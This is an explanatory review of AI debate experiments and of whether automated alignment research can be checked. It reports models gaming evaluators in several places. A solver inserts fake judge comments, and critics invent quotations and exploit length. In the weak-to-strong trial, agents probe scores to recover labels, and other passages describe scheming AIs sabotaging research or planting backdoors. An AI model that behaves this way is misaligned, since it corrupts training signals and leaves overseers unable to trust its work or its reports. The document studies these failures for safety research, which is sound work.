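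Combining several people's verdicts worked best. When the researchers grouped participants and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. They calculated this from answers they had already collected, so a new experiment should test whether the gain holds. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help; accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

After the debate, another group answered a question about a different aspect of the topic. If debate had corrected the underlying belief, this group should have done better too. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, but the 95 percent interval of 49 to 67 percent includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

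### The same debates with AI judges

The researchers also showed the debates to language models less capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
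| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models probably had the relevant facts already, so the debate could add little and could still mislead them. Most were also more accurate than the human participants, both before and after the debate. The title's contrast between people and models is therefore about how much debate changed their accuracy, not about which group was more accurate.

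To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false view of the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under this instruction from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The instructions also told the models to change their minds given strong enough reasons, so these results may partly measure how each model resolved conflicting instructions.

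Panels of AI judges tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during discussion. In seven-member panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These panel members also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

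The statements in this experiment were simple factual claims that the researchers wrote and didn't have experts check. The debaters argued for assigned positions and had not been trained to win. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a long technical argument, or a debater that had learned to exploit their weaknesses.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what a judge can gain from a critic. They used competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule. One model proposed an answer and defended it. A second copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the answer was correct.

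The researchers tested five debater-judge pairs, using a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic lowered the judges' rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

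In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For example, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by the small model gpt-oss-20B and found that it had checked the answer itself in 67 to 82 percent of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those it reached with one. The rest of the time, it mostly summarized what the debaters had said.

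Whether a debater's critiques helped depended on the difference between its ability to check answers and the judge's. The gap between a debater's own ability to check answers and its ability to produce them didn't predict this, because all five debaters were better at checking, including the two whose critiques didn't help.

A developer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The size of the benefit also depended on the instructions. With simpler instructions, one pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3.

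Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, so a developer who only wants a verdict could get one critique and skip the rebuttals. On the programming problems, a second adviser who also defended the answer did not help as much as a critic. These results apply to judging finished answers, and further rounds of argument might still be useful for training a model.

### Training a model through debate

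*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested debate as a training method on reading questions, with each debater assigned a position. Training models to win debates against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

In a larger test at Google DeepMind in 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training soon solved more.

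Without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. With debate, the same model also acted as a critic and wrote an objection, which the judge read before deciding. The researchers sampled eight verdicts on each solution. If six favored it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The true answers played no part in the reward, except in a separate run that trained directly on them for comparison. These were the highest accuracies on new problems:

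| Source of reward | Peak accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, which is about 21 more correct solutions per 1,000 problems. The researchers estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

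The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked, and so would be safer with a method that keeps working than with one that has to be stopped at the right moment. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the solver's accuracy fell, even as its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

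### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs of this experiment without a length limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. It wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but a short limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Even with a limit, the critic sometimes wrote in capital letters and called a flaw catastrophic. One version of its instructions told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic then helped the judge and improved the solver's accuracy, even though the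 replies used similar tricks.

In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that some dishonesty by the critic is acceptable, because the developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. This makes sense if false objections only force the solver to write clearer solutions. But if the critic can win as easily with false objections as with true ones, training doesn't reward the solver for being correct, as the collapse without a length limit showed.

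The researchers also trained a critic with the true answers. It became good at recognizing wrong solutions, but it improved much more slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Better critics may therefore not be enough if the judge can't follow them.

In 2026, Wells and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack them in harsh, emotional language. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it learned to first call the solution correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the easy problems explain part of the difference between the two experiments.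 The starting model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both the solver improved while the critic looked for ways to exploit the judge. The DeepMind researchers used word limits to restrain their critic, and they expect critics to normally exploit the judge without a restriction like this. Wells and colleagues' results come from early runs, so they provide little evidence of how often critics exploit the judge.

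### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they asked different things of the judge:

| Experiment | Task | Judge | Trained debaters? | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar facts | People | No | Accuracy rose 16 points |
| Carro and colleagues | The same facts | Language models | No | Mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and puzzles | Weaker models | No | Helped in three of five pairs |
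| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Weaker model | Yes | Higher accuracy, judge reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier mathematics | Weaker model | Yes | Higher accuracy, judge less reliable |

Access to information explains much of the pattern in the earlier trials. A debater who has read a hidden story can tell the judge something new, and a quotation from the story works as a certificate. When the judge can already see everything, a critic needs the skill to find an error that the judge would have missed. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were closer to the first case, since they lacked facts that the debaters had. But unlike a judge who has the story, they had no source they could use to check either side.

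The task also determines how much work a critic can save the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, the judge might still have had to solve the problem after the critic identified a real error. This removes part of the saving that makes debate attractive in theory. The benefit could be larger in tasks where the judge evaluates the reasoning itself.

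Training changes what the debaters do. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference when the debaters were untrained, while in the DeepMind experiment a rebuttal helped a weakened judge during training. Studies also disagree about training the critic. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gould and others in which adding a critic helped but optimizing it added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own early trials, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having none. Gould and others imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, which finds only behavior the original model already shows fairly often. Full training can produce new tricks, and the critic may need to learn to counter them.

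The identity of the judge matters too, but these experiments can't isolate its effect. The human judges read arguments from untrained debaters, while the AI judges in the training experiments faced debaters that had practiced against them. None of these experiments had people judge debaters trained with reinforcement learning. People might resist capital letters and invented quotations better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did, or the debaters might learn tricks that work better on people.

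### Larger differences in ability

Most of these experiments use a judge that is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight success changes as the gap in ability grows. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the study used four games, which were a debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code and a war game. It measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of 11.

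Debate had the highest success rate of the four at the same difference in ratings. In all four, success became less likely as the system under oversight grew stronger. This is a reason to proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

More steps do not always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose, hypothetically, that one large step succeeds 50 percent of the time, each of two medium steps 80 percent and each of four small steps 88 percent. If the outcomes are independent, the whole process succeeds 50 percent of the time with one step, 64 percent with two and 60 percent with four.

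Scaling laws like these could help a developer choose how many steps to use, but only if the measured pattern continues. Researchers can tell who won a game of Mafia or a debate with a known answer, but they can't check a prediction about a much more capable system that way until they have one. By then, an overseer may already be relying on the prediction.

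## Whether AI safety research can be checked more cheaply than it is done

One leading proposal for making very capable AI safe is to have AI do most of the *alignment research*, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up with AI progress. In 2023, OpenAI formed a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve alignment within four years. Filan (2023) interviewed Leike about the plan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then have it solve the rest.

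In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike, who now works at Anthropic, writes that Claude was producing almost all of the research code there, which people had mostly written by hand in early 2025. Claude also did most of the work of reading transcripts of models' behavior, and could carry out standard tasks such as evaluations mostly on its own.

Delegating safety research works only if people can tell good research from bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that research with undetected errors could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but in safety research the company might discover the error only after releasing the model, when it could be too late to correct.

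### Leike's case for delegating

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people only have to build an AI that can make more progress on alignment than they can, and then check its work, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

This saves effort if checking research takes less work than doing it. Leike's examples include sports, smartphones and ordinary jobs. Companies can't spend as much time assessing their employees as the employees spend working. If much shorter assessments revealed nothing, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped assessments would do better than those that did them. He concedes that some products are hard to judge. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them without a laboratory, and many supplements don't contain what their labels claim.

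Leike also argues that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a fair objection to trusting human research while rejecting AI research on principle. But a human's proposal usually contains honest mistakes at worst, whereas training may have selected an AI's proposal for looking right.

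AI assistance is supposed to make checking research even easier relative to doing it. In the talk introduced earlier, Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, and they can judge level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained on level one. Since confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, level two would include all alignment research whose flaws people could recognize once told about them. An assistant trained on level two could then help people judge level-three tasks, and so on.

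Leike says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. A model might detect that a task is too hard for its overseers to judge and then act without regard to what they want.

### What peer review shows

Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, an AI conference that had two committees judge the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed on 77 percent of their decisions.

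Agreement of 77 percent is better than chance, but not by as much as it seems. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. At 77 percent agreement, the second committee would reject 46 percent of the papers that the first one accepted. This fits the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if NeurIPS ran the process again.

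Leike also cites 94 percent agreement about the papers singled out for talks or special mention. That figure means little if it includes all the papers that neither committee singled out, because two committees that each picked 3 percent of the papers at random would also agree on 94 percent of them.

Both committees can also miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that a paper is correct. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line. Twelve hours of review therefore gives a noisy judgment of whether a paper is interesting and plausible, and much less assurance that its results are right.

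Access to code and logs matters more when AI writes the papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) evaluated 117 papers written by AI agents. Many looked competitive to an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscript. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, scores dropped sharply and almost all the papers fell below the acceptance threshold. None met the standard of a leading conference. The code and logs served as a certificate, which reviewers of human-written papers often lack.

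Software can reduce the human effort needed for ordinary reviews. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that combines five reviews it writes of each paper, and concludes that the system's feedback agrees with average human expert opinion. Such a system may also share the average reviewer's weaknesses.

### Delegation and household goods

Christiano and Wentworth, whose dispute about halting programs appeared earlier, also disagreed in 2022 about whether people could delegate alignment research to AI. Christiano accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. But he thought good work quickly becomes easier than fooling reviewers when the review is long and includes well-informed critics looking for holes.

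Wentworth answered with a counting argument that only a small fraction of the possible ten-page proposals that look good are also good, because each extra requirement rules out most of the candidates. In another participant's hypothetical example, 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, so a promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working.

Christiano replied that the same count applies to proposals by people, who sometimes produce good work. He suggested thinking instead about delegating to capable people with no conscience. Wentworth responded that human researchers don't pick promising documents at random. They can observe their own reasoning and trust the process that led to a proposal, as well as the proposal itself. An AI's process would be harder to trust because its real reasoning might be very different from the explanation it gives.

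Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using household products as examples. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a randomly chosen chair, keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find that it made his life worse in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For instance, he might get a sore neck without realizing that his desk and screen held his head at an awkward angle. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way, because people don't know what to look for.

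Several people replied that this shows only that checking isn't easy, not that it is harder than doing the work. One said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one. The hidden flaws in a chair would count against delegation only if noticing them were harder than building a better chair. Some of those who replied also denied that Christiano believes checking is generally easy.

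Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His candidates include whether an AI is strategically deceiving its overseers and whether it is building another AI. Suppose a safety proposal has to meet 20 conditions, and reviewers can check 19 of them perfectly but can't check the last. If half of the proposals that meet the first 19 fail the last, half of the accepted proposals will be unsafe.

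The two sides are partly answering different questions. The replies to Wentworth bear on whether human or AI researchers would give a company better research for the same effort. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely it is that a fatal flaw remains, and it can't work that out from a comparison of effort, even if checking research takes less effort than doing it.

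Mark Xu, who took part in the 2024 discussion, was more hopeful about partial checks. He thought overseers will be able to detect some forms of deception. If they find any, they can stop using the training method that produced it until they understand it better. This is useful if the company does stop and if the forms it can detect are a good guide to those it can't.

Another participant argued for delegating safety research to AI models however hard it is to check. Suppose people have models twice as capable as themselves and must align models four times as capable. If the first models are trustworthy, their help improves the odds of success, and if they aren't, more research by people alone is unlikely to change much. The argument assumes that the more capable models will arrive on schedule whatever anyone does. If a company can wait, it can do that instead of choosing between delegation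 and research by people alone.

### Judging the research or the researcher

In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its equations or by finding out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluations combine the two.

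People who review a colleague's research usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI was, so they have to examine its output more thoroughly. Researchers can gather such evidence by studying how a model behaves in cases they can check, or by inspecting its internal workings, but they then have to predict how it will behave in cases they can't check.

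Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies on a test. Ordinary empirical science takes more judgment, because someone has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. He thinks a lot of alignment research is empirical work of this kind, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging such work.

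Carlsmith is more worried about *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. One example is an argument about which safety methods would still work on an AI much more capable than any that exists. Long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that people have a weaker record of evaluating this kind of work. He would automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest, such as debate and tools for inspecting models.

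In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports little progress on hard tasks that lack a clear standard, despite much of a year's work. But he considers much alignment research measurable, and says decisions based on taste take only a small fraction of his team's time. Those decisions can still matter a great deal if they include what to measure and whether the results justify releasing a model.

### Trials with a score

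The most successful trials of automated alignment research have used problems with a numerical score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's error-prone labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

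The scoring program was easy to run, but the agents found ways around it. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a set of programming problems, they ran the code instead of learning from the weak model. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the old ones, new ones appeared.

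A high score also didn't guarantee a useful method. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods in Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than it would have taken to propose them. This supports Leike's view, but it is their impression, and they didn't report how many hours they spent.

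Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger trial at Anthropic, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases.

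The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But those attempts were cheap. Five agents running for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost $960 in model fees. One person working eight hours at the $150 an hour the researchers paid would cost $1,200.

Checking took several steps. One AI monitor read the agents' code before it ran. A separate program scored the trained models, including on a test that the agents didn't know about, and an AI auditor then questioned the best ones. Another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, though it may have missed some. In most of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

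In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent in an AI-run audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is close to Leike's proposal that one model help align a stronger one, but the test covered only ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers already knew how to test for.

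In these trials, people did much of the verification work beforehand by building tests and making them hard to cheat. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck. People may still be needed to design them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that human researchers were pivotal in creating new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, and that AI agents were not good enough at locating cheating. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but their agents already had a score to improve.

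### Trials without a score

Agents have done worse on open-ended research, and checking their work has taken much longer. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have AI carry out a research project with little human help. Only one, on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, produced a finished paper. Three language models and a human expert reviewed the paper for the conference where it appeared.

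Kirgis and colleagues ran a stricter test on general AI research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each, and asked the original authors to grade the papers the agents wrote. The graders rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, but they used small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Newer models might also do better.

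The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Here AI was better at criticizing research than at doing it, as Leike would expect, but the criticism didn't lead to good papers.

Grading took experts days, so the study covered only two papers. Two eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost $2,400. The agents used less than half of their credits, so each paper cost under $1,500 in model fees. Checking a bad paper therefore probably cost more than producing it, but far less than the months of work behind each original.

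### Combining many results

Even if every study is sound, someone has to decide what the studies together imply about a model's safety. Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the hardest steps to check. Suppose ten studies indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all ten mislead when it is false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 10 percent.

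Copies of one AI model are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do. AI can also produce so many studies that nobody has time to trace how they depend on each other. And it can make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent puts a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

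Leike suggests asking models to repeat their most interesting experiments many times. That would expose lucky results, but not a false assumption that every repetition shares. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, doubt that existing forms of debate can solve this problem either, because debate doesn't yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

### When the AI is trying to deceive

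All of these problems can arise even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. An AI that covertly pursues its own goals, which researchers call *scheming*, could also sabotage its research or deliberately do poor work. It could behave well whenever it expected people to check, so its record on tasks they can check would be poor evidence of how it behaves on tasks they can't.

Carlsmith describes three ways to automate research despite this risk. Developers could use AI systems that lack the long-term goals scheming requires. They could detect scheming or prevent it in training. As a temporary and dangerous last resort, they could accept work from a possible schemer only where they can check it thoroughly enough to catch sabotage. This last option would suit empirical research better than conceptual research. The checking is still demanding, since *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End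 Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human and AI auditors each caught about half of the flaws planted in such research.

In his 2022 essay, Leike made an exception for deliberate deception. A malicious AI could plant a hidden behavior in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code. The reviewer also couldn't safely run suspicious code to see what it does. Leike wrote that rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.
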